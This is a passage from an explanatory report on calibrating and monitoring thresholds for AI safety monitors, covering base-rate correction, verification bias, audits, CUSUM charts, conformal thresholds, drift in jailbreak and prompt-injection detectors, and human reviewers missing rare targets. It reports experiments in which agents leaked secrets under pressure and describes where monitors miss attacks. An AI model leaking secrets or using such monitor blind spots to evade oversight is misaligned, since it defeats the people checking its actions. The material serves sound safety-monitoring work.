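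A change in the monitored model can also make the flag rate misleading. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on versions of harmful conversations in which the model had refused to help. They counted these conversations as benign because no harm followed. One monitor design flagged at least 82% of them on each of the nine language models used to run it. A refusal that mentioned signs of fraud tended to raise the suspicion score, because the monitor's task was to judge what the user intended. If a developer trains its model to refuse more often, harm may fall sharply while the flag rate hardly changes.

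The monitor itself may drift, for instance when a supplier updates the language model behind it. Running it again on stored cases would reveal this. Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, does something similar when its estimate of the share of views going to policy-violating content appears to rise. Staff run the labelling model again on the same items, and experts check the items with the most influence on the estimate before anyone accepts the rise as real (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). In many policy areas, day-to-day changes in the estimate came less from sampling error than from labelling quality and shifts in the mix of topics.

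### From the flag rate to the base rate

If the company knows its monitor's error rates, it can work backwards from flags to danger. Writing q for the flag rate, q = πD + (1 − π)F, which rearranges to:

π = (q − F) / (D − F)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for disease surveys. It subtracts the flags expected if no traffic were dangerous, then scales up the remainder to account for missed cases.

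*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the estimator to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. A separate validation study put the test's detection rate at 94.1% and its false positive rate at 3.1%. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data were compatible with a prevalence anywhere from zero to nearly 10%. About four fifths of the variance came from uncertainty in the false positive rate, because the validation study included only 32 people without HIV.

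This problem is much worse when dangerous actions are rarer. Suppose the company labels 100,000 harmless actions and the middle setting flags 100 of them. The company correctly estimates F at 0.1%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.08% to 0.12%. With 1,008 flags a day, it would estimate 260 dangerous actions a day using the lower figure and −240 using the upper one, when the true number is 10. It would need about 62 million labelled harmless actions, or two months of its entire traffic, to reduce the standard error to five dangerous actions a day.

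An analyst who gets a negative estimate at least knows that something is wrong. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to estimate how often pairs of reviewers make similar points, sets negative estimates to zero. That is reasonable for a quantity that can't be negative, but a company that did the same might mistake an uninformative result for evidence of a low rate.

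Pinterest normally reports its uncorrected figure, but corrects it when the labelling model's false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of views are of violating content, a labeller with a 0.1% false positive rate and 90% detection would overstate prevalence by 90%. They therefore devote most of their validation budget to harmless items.

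The correction also fails if the monitor is too weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that when D is barely above F, the denominator is close to zero, so small errors in q cause large swings in the estimate. It also notes that reusing measured error rates on a new model assumes the judge makes the same kinds of error on it. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an extreme case from a live system of transaction agents, where an automated judge flagged nothing in one batch. Reweighting zero flags could not recover the true defect rate, which had to come from human labels.

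The company can avoid most of the trouble with F by reviewing its flags. If reviewers confirm that 8 of the 1,008 are dangerous, it can divide 8 by the detection rate D, which is 80%, to estimate that there were 10 dangerous cases in total. The estimate then depends on D, which is hard to measure because the company has to know how many dangerous cases the monitor missed.

### Verification bias

If reviewers look only at flagged actions, every dangerous action they find is one the monitor caught. The measured detection rate is then 100%, no matter how many dangerous actions the monitor missed. Medical researchers call this verification bias, which arises when a test's result influences who receives the definitive examination.

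*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 people screened for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have cancer. If only people who had biopsies are counted, the scan appears to detect 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But the biopsies found cancer in two thirds of those tested after an abnormal scan and one eighth of those tested after a normal scan. Applying these rates to everyone screened gives about 67 cancers in the abnormal group and 50 in the normal group, so the corrected detection rate is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

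This correction, known as the Begg and Greenes method, assumes that only the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. A company would break that assumption if it investigated unflagged actions mainly after complaints, because actions that draw complaints are more likely to be dangerous than other unflagged actions. Treating them as typical would greatly overstate the number of dangerous actions the monitor missed.

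The correction is also very sensitive to single cases. The corrected detection rate would have been 77% if 2 of the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found cancer, and 87% if only 1 had. Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in a published study of a cervical cancer test. The study reported 100% detection after correction, but one missed case would have reduced that to 70%.

*CARE* (2026) describes a review system for customer-service agents. It counts cases that the system never selects for checking as neither passes nor failures, and treats the rate of confirmed failures as a lower bound on the true rate. This is sound if the confirmations are correct, but the bound can change when the threshold changes. In the running example, raising the threshold from loose to strict reduces confirmed dangerous actions from 9 a day to 7, even though the agents' behavior hasn't changed. Managers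 who thought the agents had become safer might raise the threshold again.

### Auditing unflagged actions

To find misses, the company has to review some of the actions the monitor did not flag, as OpenAI does with a random sample of unflagged activity. The simplest method gives every unflagged action the same chance of selection. At the middle setting there are two misses among about 999,000 unflagged actions, so reviewing 1,000 of them a day would turn up one miss roughly every 500 days.

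A stratified audit divides the unflagged actions into groups and samples the riskier groups more heavily. The company could use its loose threshold as the dividing line and review 1,000 actions from each side:

| Group of unflagged actions | Actions per day | Misses per day | Audited per day | Actions each audited one represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between the loose and middle thresholds | 9,001 | 1 | 1,000 | 9 |
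| Below the loose threshold | about 990,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 990 |

The last column gives the weights. A miss found in the upper group counts as 9 misses, and one found in the lower group counts as 990. Without these weights, the audit would overstate how common misses are, because it samples the upper group, where misses are more likely, at a higher rate.

Over 90 days, the company would expect to find 10 misses in the upper group, which correctly implies one a day. It would probably find none in the lower group, and would then estimate the monitor's detection rate at 8 out of 9, or 89%. About one time in eleven, it would find a single miss there, which would add 11 misses a day to the estimate and lower the estimated detection rate to 40%. The true rate is 80%. The estimated number of misses is right on average, but any one quarter's result could be far off.

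Pinterest samples items in proportion to their views and a risk score, adds a small constant so that every item has some chance of selection, and weights each result by one over the item's probability of selection. In three policy areas, using the risk score raised the share of violating items in the sample by 6 to 11 times. In simulations with 10,000 labels by Dobi and colleagues, including the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Favouring high scores much more aggressively made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the ordinary score, because a few low-scoring items with very large weights dominated the result. An outdated risk score widened the interval by up to 63% but introduced almost no bias.

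Sampling cases by their true type can help when testing a reviewer or an automated grader. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a natural sample of 100 items contains only two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. With 40 defects, each miss would change it by 2.5 points, but the overall results would need reweighting to match the real share of defects.

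Auditors make mistakes, and weighting multiplies them. If an auditor wrongly marks one harmless action in 1,000 as dangerous, the lower group will produce about one false miss a day, which the weighting counts as 990. A second reviewer should therefore check every apparent miss before it enters the estimate.

### How many clean audits are enough

Suppose an audit of n randomly chosen unflagged actions finds no dangerous ones. If the true share of dangerous actions among all unflagged actions is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives p of about 3/n, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for drug trials that report no adverse events, provided the sample is larger than 30.

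For the company, with about a million unflagged actions a day and five minutes per review, the rule gives:

| Clean audits | Upper limit on the dangerous share | Upper limit on misses per day | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 25 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 250 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 2,500 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 25,000 |

The company learns little about its detection rate even from the last row. With 8 catches a day and at most 10 misses, the monitor detects at least 44% of dangerous actions. An audit of that size also has only about a 55% chance of finding no misses, because the true rate is two misses per million. At 1,000 reviews a day, the audit would take 300 days, and the rate might well change in that time.

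The company could test detection with much less effort by planting dangerous actions. If the monitor caught all of 300 planted actions, the rule of three would put its miss rate on such actions at no more than 1%, with 95% confidence. If the true detection rate were 80%, an estimate from 300 planted actions would have a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. But real offenders may use methods that the planted actions don't resemble.

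*When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026), a study of models that select promising designs in place of laboratory tests, shows how badly an unrepresentative audit can mislead. In the paper, certifying a failure rate of at most 1% takes about 300 audits, which must sample the process in which the model is actually used. Two of the models had failure rates of 24.7% and 25.2% on ordinary data, but when each was used to select designs, one never failed and the other always did. This is a reason to draw a safety monitor's audits from live traffic, including whatever unusual tasks and users it contains.

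### Estimating a change from unlabelled scores

Labels take time, and a surge may be over before auditors find it. Saerens and colleagues proposed a way to estimate a new base rate from a classifier's outputs alone, using a general statistical technique called expectation-maximisation (EM). It needs a monitor that produces calibrated probabilities and works as follows:

1. Start with the old base rate as a guess.
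2. Adjust every action's probability to that guess, using the odds correction from the previous section.
3. Average the adjusted probabilities. The average is the new guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

For example, suppose a monitor outputs only 80% or 20%, and its developer calibrated it on data that were half dangerous. In new traffic, 26% of cases receive the higher output. The average output is about 36%, which becomes the second guess. Adjusting the outputs for a 36% base rate and averaging again gives 27%. Repeating the process gives 22%, and the guesses eventually settle at 10%. The Rogan-Gladen formula gives the same answer, with D at 80% and F at 20%. With finer scores, EM can use the whole distribution, whereas the flag rate uses only the share of scores above the threshold.

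Saerens and colleagues tested EM on artificial data in which the true share of one class was 10%. EM estimated 14.7% on average, and a method that extends the Rogan-Gladen correction to several classes estimated 18.1%. On three medical data sets with a true share of 20%, EM estimated 18.0%, 24.6% and 24.8%. Such estimates are useful when the condition is common, but an error of 4.7 percentage points on a million actions puts the count off by 47,000.

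Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, explain that EM needs fully calibrated probabilities to converge on the true rate. Their method has a weaker calibration requirement and gave better estimates than EM on standard sets of small images and handwritten digits. However, it counts each case as whichever class is most probable. At the company, even a flag at the strict setting has only a 6.5% chance of being real, so the method would probably count most dangerous actions as harmless.

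Both methods also assume label shift. If a new tool makes harmless actions score higher, EM's estimate of the proportion of dangerous actions will rise even if the true proportion hasn't changed. If attackers find a method that scores low, the score distribution barely changes and EM doesn't detect the attacks. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) notes that estimating class proportions under other kinds of shift generally requires extra assumptions or domain knowledge. A company could reasonably use EM to decide where to audit next, but it shouldn't move a threshold based on the estimate alone.

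### Detecting a change without reacting to noise

Whichever measure the company follows, it needs a rule for deciding when a change is large enough to investigate. A fixed limit on each day's figure detects sudden jumps well but is slow to detect a modest, lasting rise. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses over time:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

Here zₜ is the day's figure minus its usual mean, divided by its usual standard deviation. The allowance k, often half the shift the operator wants to detect, stops ordinary variation from accumulating. The chart signals a change when S exceeds a limit h.

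The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives average waiting times for a chart that watches for both rises and falls, with k = 0.5 and h = 5. With no real change, it produces a false signal every 465 observations. It detects a lasting shift of one standard deviation after 10.4 observations, while a chart that signals only when a single figure is three standard deviations from the mean takes 43.9. Changing h trades delay against false signals. The figures for 4 and 8 below come from a standard approximation by the statistician David Siegmund:

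| Limit h | Average days between false signals | Average days to detect a shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 170 | about 8 |
| 5 | 465 | 10 |
| 8 | about 9,600 | about 16 |

Doubling the limit from 4 to 8 roughly doubles the delay but makes false signals more than 50 times rarer. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025), which applies CUSUM to groups of AI agents, also gives a delay that grows at most linearly with the limit. But eight extra days may be too many for a danger that could do serious harm within a week.

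Delay and false alarms trade off, so a fair comparison between detectors has to hold one constant. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) compares detectors that monitor a language model's output for the start of a false statement, all set to the same average interval between false alarms. At that setting, accumulating scores over successive tokens (the small units of text a model produces) cut the average delay by 3.4 tokens.

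Which count the company charts matters more than fine adjustments to h. If the counts vary only by chance, daily flags at the middle setting have a standard deviation of about 32. A rise from 10 to 20 dangerous actions a day would add 8 flags, or a quarter of a standard deviation, and a chart of flags would take a long time to detect it. The same rise would increase confirmed catches from 8 to 16 a day, almost three standard deviations, and a chart of confirmed catches would probably signal within about three days.

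These waiting times assume that each day's figure is independent of the last and that the operator knows the usual mean and variation. Real traffic has weekly cycles and gradual trends, so false signals may be much more frequent. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) tested CUSUM on simulated medical risk models and found that false alarms and missed shifts depended far more on the simulated group of patients than on the disease. A limit tuned on one group didn't work reliably on another, so a company would need to set h using its own past traffic.

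### A dead band around the break-even point

A signal from the chart is a reason to rerun stored cases, check the mix of traffic and audit more actions. If the company then concludes that the base rate has changed, it still has to decide whether the change is large enough to justify a new threshold.

Suppose the company is at the strict setting and there are 18 dangerous actions a day, the break-even point with the middle setting. The company estimates this number by dividing confirmed catches by the detection rate. Chance gives the daily estimate a standard deviation of about 5, so it would be above 18 on roughly half of days. If the company set its threshold by each day's estimate, it would keep switching for no benefit, and each switch would change its reviewers' workload by about 900 flags.

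A dead band prevents this by leaving the threshold unchanged while the estimate stays within a set range. The company might move to the middle setting only when its seven-day average exceeds 25 and return to strict only when the average falls below 12. The average has a standard deviation of about 2, so random variation would seldom move it from 18 to either limit. Waiting does little harm because the two settings perform similarly near the break-even point. Staying at strict with 25 dangerous actions a day is as bad as 350 extra false alarms, and staying at middle with 12 is as bad as 300.

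In experiments by Saerens and colleagues, correcting a classifier for a change in class proportions when none had occurred reduced accuracy slightly, from 87.0% to 86.9%. They advised adjusting only after a statistical test shows a significant change. Pinterest applies a similar principle to alerts, notifying staff only when a weekly shift exceeds the smallest change that its data can reliably detect. In three policy areas, the smallest detectable change was 5% to 6.5% of the average level, with between 10,000 and 100,000 labels a day.

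The band can be asymmetrical. If a missed action could do lasting harm, the company could lower its threshold after a few days of strong evidence and wait several weeks before raising it again. Even a long wait would not be enough if the lower threshold was deterring offenders.

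## Experiments on monitor thresholds and on human reviewers

The example company's calculations are based on a known false positive rate at each threshold. In practice, the company has to measure this rate on past cases and hope that new ones score the same way. Researchers have tested how well this works for AI monitors. Psychologists have run related experiments on people, which are relevant because the reviewers who check a monitor's flags also decide how suspicious something must look before they act.

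### Setting one threshold from calibration data

Conformal risk control selects a threshold that keeps an error rate under a chosen ceiling. It needs a set of labelled cases, called calibration data, but no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced the method. In July 2026, *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* applied it to monitors that read a language model's output while the model is still writing. To limit false alarms, an operator would do the following:

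1. Choose a ceiling ε on the share of harmless sequences that the monitor may flag.
2. Collect n harmless sequences from the same source as the live traffic.
3. Run the monitor on each one and record the highest suspicion score it reaches at any step.
4. For each possible threshold, count the sequences whose highest score is above it. Call this number k.
5. Use the lowest threshold for which (k + 1)/(n + 1) is no greater than ε.

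With 199 harmless sequences and a 5% ceiling on the false positive rate, the threshold may flag nine of them, because (9 + 1)/200 is 5%. If the next harmless sequence comes from the same source as the other 199, then by symmetry its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 200. The monitor flags it only if it ranks in the top ten, which has a 5% chance of happening.

This is an average over all the calibration sets the operator could have drawn. The operator has only one, and nearly half of the possible sets of 199 sequences would give a threshold whose actual false positive rate is above 5%, usually by a percentage point or two. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* therefore also tests a stricter version, which keeps the rate under the ceiling for all but a small fraction of calibration sets. This version sets a higher threshold, so the monitor catches less.

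Both versions need a minimum number of harmless cases before they can set any useful threshold. The figures for 95% confidence below come from a formula that Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, uses for monitors that read a model's activations:

| Ceiling on false positives | Harmless cases needed, average guarantee | Harmless cases needed, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
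| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 29,956 |

At these minimum sizes, the threshold is the highest score in the calibration set, so one unusual case can determine it. The company has plenty of harmless traffic and could easily collect more cases.

The same procedure can cap the miss rate, but doing so requires labelled dangerous cases, which are scarce. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a study of safety guarantees for agents that use tools, notes that with n labelled violations, the method has to block everything if the miss-rate ceiling is below about 1/(n + 1). A ceiling of 1% therefore requires at least 99 dangerous cases. At the middle setting, the company would confirm that many in under two weeks, but all of them would have scored above the middle threshold, so verification bias would make them unsuitable.

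### How the simple threshold performed

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* compared conformal thresholds with a more elaborate method called e-valuator. A conformal monitor raises an alarm as soon as one score passes a fixed level. At each step, e-valuator uses all the scores so far to estimate how many times more likely they would be if the output were bad than if it were good. It raises an alarm when this ratio passes a limit.

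In one experiment, a monitor had to flag wrong answers to competition mathematics problems before the model finished writing them. The models answered step by step, and a separate model scored each step. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems, and the much weaker Mistral-7B solved 26%. Two further experiments used harmful content: conversations in which testers had tried to provoke a model into harmful replies, and a set of single exchanges called FineHarm.

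The conformal thresholds kept false alarms under the ceiling in all of these tests. One version of e-valuator exceeded the ceiling on Mistral's answers when it was set at 5% and at 10%. In mathematics, the e-valuators caught more wrong answers but took longer, while the simple thresholds raised alarms about halfway through. The simple thresholds caught the most on FineHarm, and one of the e-valuators caught the most on the testers' conversations.

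The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice between methods. The monitors caught nearly everything on FineHarm, where the scores came from a model trained for that exact task. Detection never reached 80% on the testers' conversations, where a general-purpose safety classifier supplied the scores. At a ceiling of 30%, detection fell from over 90% to about 50% when the researchers replaced the mathematics scorer with Mistral's own confidence in its words, which takes almost no compute to calculate.

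These ceilings are far too high for the example company. Even a 5% ceiling, applied to each action, would allow 50,000 false alarms a day. The experiments support the method, but they don't show how much a monitor would catch with a ceiling of 0.1% or 0.01%.

### When live traffic differs from the calibration data

The guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same source as the calibration data. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested it under that condition, using a threshold meant to miss at most 10% of each growth in images of the gut. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average miss rate was 9.87%.

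A guarantee about false alarms concerns only harmless cases, so it still holds if only the base rate changes, but it can fail if the harmless cases themselves change. Suppose 10% of the company's harmless traffic starts to come from a new tool absent from the calibration data. If the monitor flags everything the tool does, a 5% false positive rate rises to 14.5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a limit on how much any such shift can weaken the guarantee, and this limit grows with the distance between the old and new distributions. They also show how to correct for a known shift by giving more weight to the calibration cases that have become more common. The correction can't help with the new tool, because no calibration case resembles it.

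Several experiments from late 2026 measured how far real thresholds drift. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They set thresholds to flag 5% of harmless prompts, using 200 prompts from a curated collection, and then tested them on prompts from real users. One detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless ones, depending on the model it was protecting. On a second set of real prompts, 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model flagged more than 5% of the harmless ones. Thresholds set on equally small samples of real prompts gave fewer false alarms, so the small sample size did not cause the excess.

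Recalibrating on real prompts brought MTK's false positive rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but on one model, Llama-2, its average detection rate fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. The threshold set on curated data had been too low for real traffic, which made the detector look far better than it was. Small errors in a threshold can also greatly change the detection rate for a single type of attack. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11% of one type at a false positive rate of 5.4% and all of it at 7.6%.

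*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) reports a worse failure in an agent guardrail that compares texts for similarity. At its chosen threshold, the guardrail flagged none of 192 harmless calibration cases. If new cases had resembled those, the true false positive rate would very probably have been below 1.6%. On new kinds of request and new source formats, the guardrail flagged 7.8% of harmless replies from one model and 35.9% from another. Raising the threshold until no calibration case was flagged had also cut detections on the first model from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19, so the operator would have lost most detections without getting the low false positive rate.

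Gao set thresholds on tests in which attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads. Thresholds meant to give false alarms in at most 10% of cases gave them in 18.7% and 20.0%. Another test, on office software, had only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% limit on false alarms, so the procedure set no threshold. This is better than setting an unsupported threshold, but it leaves the operator without a monitor.

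This suggests that the company should calibrate the threshold on its own recent traffic and check it after every new tool or model. The check takes little work because almost all of the company's flags are false, so the live flag rate is very close to the false positive rate.

### Tuning for threats that nobody has seen

An operator might hope to prepare for new attacks by tuning the threshold on a broad collection of old ones. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested this idea on image classifiers, where the monitor's task was to reject images that the classifier would get wrong. They built 24 monitors and exposed each to nine threats: three sets of unfamiliar objects, three kinds of image distortion and three deliberate attacks. For each threat, they tuned the threshold on four different data sets, which contained:

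- ordinary images only
- ordinary images and examples of the coming threat
- ordinary images and examples of the other eight threats
- ordinary images and examples of all nine

Thresholds worked best when they were tuned on ordinary images and only the threat the monitor would later face. Adding the other eight threats made the thresholds worse, and including the later threat among them no longer helped because the others diluted it. When the later threat was unknown, the best approach was to tune on ordinary images alone and balance the detection rate against the share of correct predictions accepted. In one example, the mixed threats spread the scores so widely that the tuned threshold was too high or too low, depending on the measure of success.

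Tuning the threshold by F1, a common measure that combines precision and detection rate, also failed badly in 116 of 864 trials, producing a threshold that rejected every image.

Image classifiers in 2024 were very different from today's agents, and these threats did not involve people adapting to a monitor. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a threshold tuned on a large archive of past attacks will suit the next attack. A company that knows which attack to expect can tune the threshold for it. Otherwise, it is safer to set the threshold from harmless traffic and to assume that any detection rate measured on past attacks applies only to those attacks.

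### Counting by call and by episode

Raghav's experiments (October 2026) on agents that leak secrets show how much depends on the unit in which an operator counts false alarms. In each episode, another agent pressed the monitored agent for up to 20 rounds to reveal a secret, such as a password-like token. Some agents gave in and others refused throughout. With the model Qwen3-32B, the classifier scored only the calls made after the agent had first read the file holding the secret, up to and including any first leak. A monitor running on every call could therefore raise further false alarms that Raghav did not measure. The per-call threshold flagged 5% of calls in development episodes where nobody asked for the secret, and these are the results on new episodes:

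| Threshold | Calls flagged in episodes without a leak | Episodes without a leak that had a flag | Leaking episodes caught by the first leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set per call | 77 of 1,407 (5.5%) | 30 of 51 (59%) | 33 of 38 (87%) |
| Set per episode | 2 of 1,407 (0.1%) | 2 of 51 (4%) | 10 of 38 (26%) |

The per-call threshold performed almost exactly as intended, yet it raised at least one false alarm in 59% of the episodes in which the agent never leaked anything. A typical episode had 23 scored calls, each of which could raise one. If the errors had been independent, about 69% of these episodes would have had a false alarm, but the false alarms tended to cluster in the same episodes.

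Raghav then chose a much stricter threshold that flagged only about one harmless episode in 20, the kind of rate an operator would need before letting a flag halt an agent. At that threshold, the monitor caught only 26% of leaking episodes by their first leak. There were just 38 leaking episodes, so the 95% interval runs from 3% to 58%. The result also somewhat overstates the monitor's performance, because Raghav picked this threshold on the test episodes to illustrate the trade-off. A per-episode threshold set on the training episodes flagged 29% of the harmless test episodes instead of 5%.

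On a second model, gpt-oss-20b, a classifier that read the model's private reasoning showed the same pattern. The per-call threshold caught 14 of 30 leaking episodes and flagged 7 of 27 harmless ones. The per-episode threshold caught 6 and flagged 1.

Conformal risk control avoids the mismatch if the operator calibrates on the highest score in each episode, as in the procedure above. It would also have been stricter than Raghav was, allowing one flagged episode instead of two with 51 harmless episodes and a 5% ceiling. The operator still needs to choose the unit carefully if a system retries failed tasks, because the user may then experience several episodes as one job.

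Raghav tried to improve the strict setting by halting only when a second detector, reading the same input, agreed with the first. The best pairing caught 9 of the 38 leaking episodes, one fewer than the original classifier alone. *Combining Cost Constrained Runtime Monitors for AI Safety* (Hua et al., 2025) reported better results from combining monitors. It used the Neyman-Pearson lemma to allocate interventions across several monitors, and more than doubled detection in a code review task compared with a simple baseline.

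### Rare targets and the people who look for them

Human reviewers may judge the same action differently depending on how common danger is, while a monitor that scores each action separately does not. For reviewers who see only flagged actions, the share that are dangerous is the monitor's precision, which falls from 6.5% at the company's strict setting to 0.09% at the loose one. Lowering the monitor's threshold therefore makes real danger rarer in the reviewers' queue, even if it stays just as common in the traffic.

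Experiments on visual search suggest that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Participants look at a series of images and report whether each contains a target, while the experimenter varies how many do. When Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the proportion of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have since found it with letters, driving hazards, moving objects, baggage scans, mammograms and pictures of skin lesions.

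Much of the effect comes from people raising their own threshold. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, explains that when targets become rare, misses increase and false alarms usually decrease, as they would if someone moved along a fixed ROC curve. People also stop searching sooner, which is a real loss of performance because they have examined less of the image. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compares searches with targets in 10% and 50% of images, and attributes most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention.

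A stricter standard for rare targets can be rational, since the expected-cost criterion also sets a higher threshold when danger becomes rarer and the costs stay the same. But reviewers may respond to rarity more than to cost. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people received different rewards for finding different targets. Larger rewards for rare targets improved their detection, but when reward and frequency conflicted, frequency had the stronger influence. A company that tells its reviewers that a miss has become ten times as serious should not assume that they will adjust by the amount the criterion requires.

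Training does not remove the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss more targets when targets are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and US airport security staff. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, in work where as few as 0.3% of cases contain a target. It is unclear from these miss rates how many misses were due to rarity, because the tasks also differ in difficulty and working conditions.

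The effect has also been hard to reduce. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, including slower responses, pairs of searchers and extra targets of a more common kind. The only one that helped was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether each answer was right. People then detected more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms, so the bursts seem to have lowered people's thresholds more than they improved their ability to tell targets from non-targets.

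For example, suppose the company's reviewers miss 20% of the dangerous actions in the strict setting's queue and 30% in the middle setting's queue, where dangerous actions are eight times rarer. The monitor passes on 7 dangerous actions a day at the strict setting and 8 at the middle one, so reviewers would confirm 5.6 a day at either setting. The middle setting would add 900 false alarms a day without increasing the number of dangerous actions confirmed. Nobody has measured these miss rates for people who review AI agents, but the company could measure them by planting known cases in each queue.

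### Judgements that widen as true cases become rare

Other experiments have found that people become more willing to report a target when it is rare. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed participants dots ranging from blue to purple and asked whether each was blue. At first, half the dots came from the blue end. As that share gradually fell to 6%, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple.

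The researchers found the same thing with more complex judgements. Participants started to see neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and to judge innocuous requests unethical when unethical requests became rare. This happened even when the researchers warned participants about it or paid them to resist it.

The two effects involve different tasks. In a typical search experiment, the target is obvious once found, and people miss it because they stop looking or expect to find nothing. In Levari and colleagues' experiments, the object is in plain view, and the difficulty is deciding whether it belongs to the category. Reviewers of AI systems do both kinds of task, such as finding one unauthorised command in a long record of an agent's work and deciding whether a chemistry question is hazardous.

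*Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of expert and novice readers of blood samples, notes that when people do not know how common targets are, the direction of the prevalence effect can depend on whether they are told after each answer if it was right. A plausible reason is that people who get this feedback when targets are rare learn that most of their positive answers are wrong, so they become stricter. Without feedback, they may compare each case with the ones they have just seen, so a mildly suspicious request stands out after a long run of innocent ones. Feedback can't be the whole explanation, though, because people in Wolfe's experiments also missed rare targets during periods without feedback.

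Reviewers who dismiss a flag rarely learn whether they were right. The company might therefore expect reviewers to apply stricter standards where danger is hidden in long records and looser ones where policy is vague. This is an extrapolation from experiments with dots, faces and scans, so the company should test it on its own staff.

A widening standard of what counts as dangerous could also distort the company's estimate of its base rate, which depends on confirmed catches. Suppose dangerous actions fall from 10 a day to 5, so that true catches at the middle setting fall from 8 to 4. If reviewers come to regard just 4 of the 1,000 daily false alarms as dangerous, without anyone deciding to change the standard, they will still confirm 8 cases a day and the company will see no improvement.

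The company can detect such changes by mixing old cases with settled labels into the daily queue. If reviewers start to dismiss cases they used to confirm, their standard has become stricter or their attention has slipped. If they start to confirm cases they used to dismiss, their standard has become looser. The company should keep checking for a while after a surge ends, because the skin lesion study found that the effects of one set of cases carried over into the next.

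### From the laboratory to one in a million

Most laboratory experiments on rare targets use rates between 1% and 10%. The closest evidence on much rarer targets comes from a smartphone game in which players search luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players had a 92% detection rate for items that appeared more than 1% of the time and a 27% rate for the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. However, players encountered illegal items of some kind much more often than 0.15% of the time, so they had regular practice at finding something.

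An experiment in which only one trial in a million contains a target is hardly possible. Observing 100 targets would require 100 million trials, which would take one person about 70 years of full-time work at five seconds each. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each case would see a target about once in 40 years. Most reviewers would never see one, and no laboratory result shows how people perform on something they have never encountered outside training. Extrapolating from the rise in missed targets from 7% to 30% would be guesswork, because nobody knows whether the miss rate keeps rising or levels off as targets become rarer.

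The laboratory rates are more relevant to a reviewer's queue. If one action in a million were dangerous, about 0.7% of the flags at the company's strict setting would be for dangerous actions, close to the 1% in Wolfe's experiment. At the middle setting, the share would be 0.08%, which is within the range of the rarest items in the luggage game. The experiments therefore suggest that reviewers would miss many of the dangerous actions in such queues, and more at the middle setting, where the threshold is lower, but they don't show how many.

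Planted cases would let the company measure reviewers' detection rate, but they can also change that rate. If planted cases make up 5% of the queue, reviewers are no longer working at a base rate of 0.7%, and they may well be more alert than before. A detection rate measured this way applies only as long as the company keeps planting cases at about the same rate.

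## Cancer screening when cut-offs were moved under pressure

Bowel cancer screening works much like AI monitoring. A cheap test scores many people, most of them healthy, and a few specialists examine those who score above a cut-off. When specialists run short, a health service has to raise the cut-off, let waiting lists grow or test fewer people. The Netherlands raised its cut-off in 2014, partway through the first year of a national programme, and researchers later counted the cancers the test had missed at each cut-off.

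### A blood reading, a cut-off and a colonoscopy

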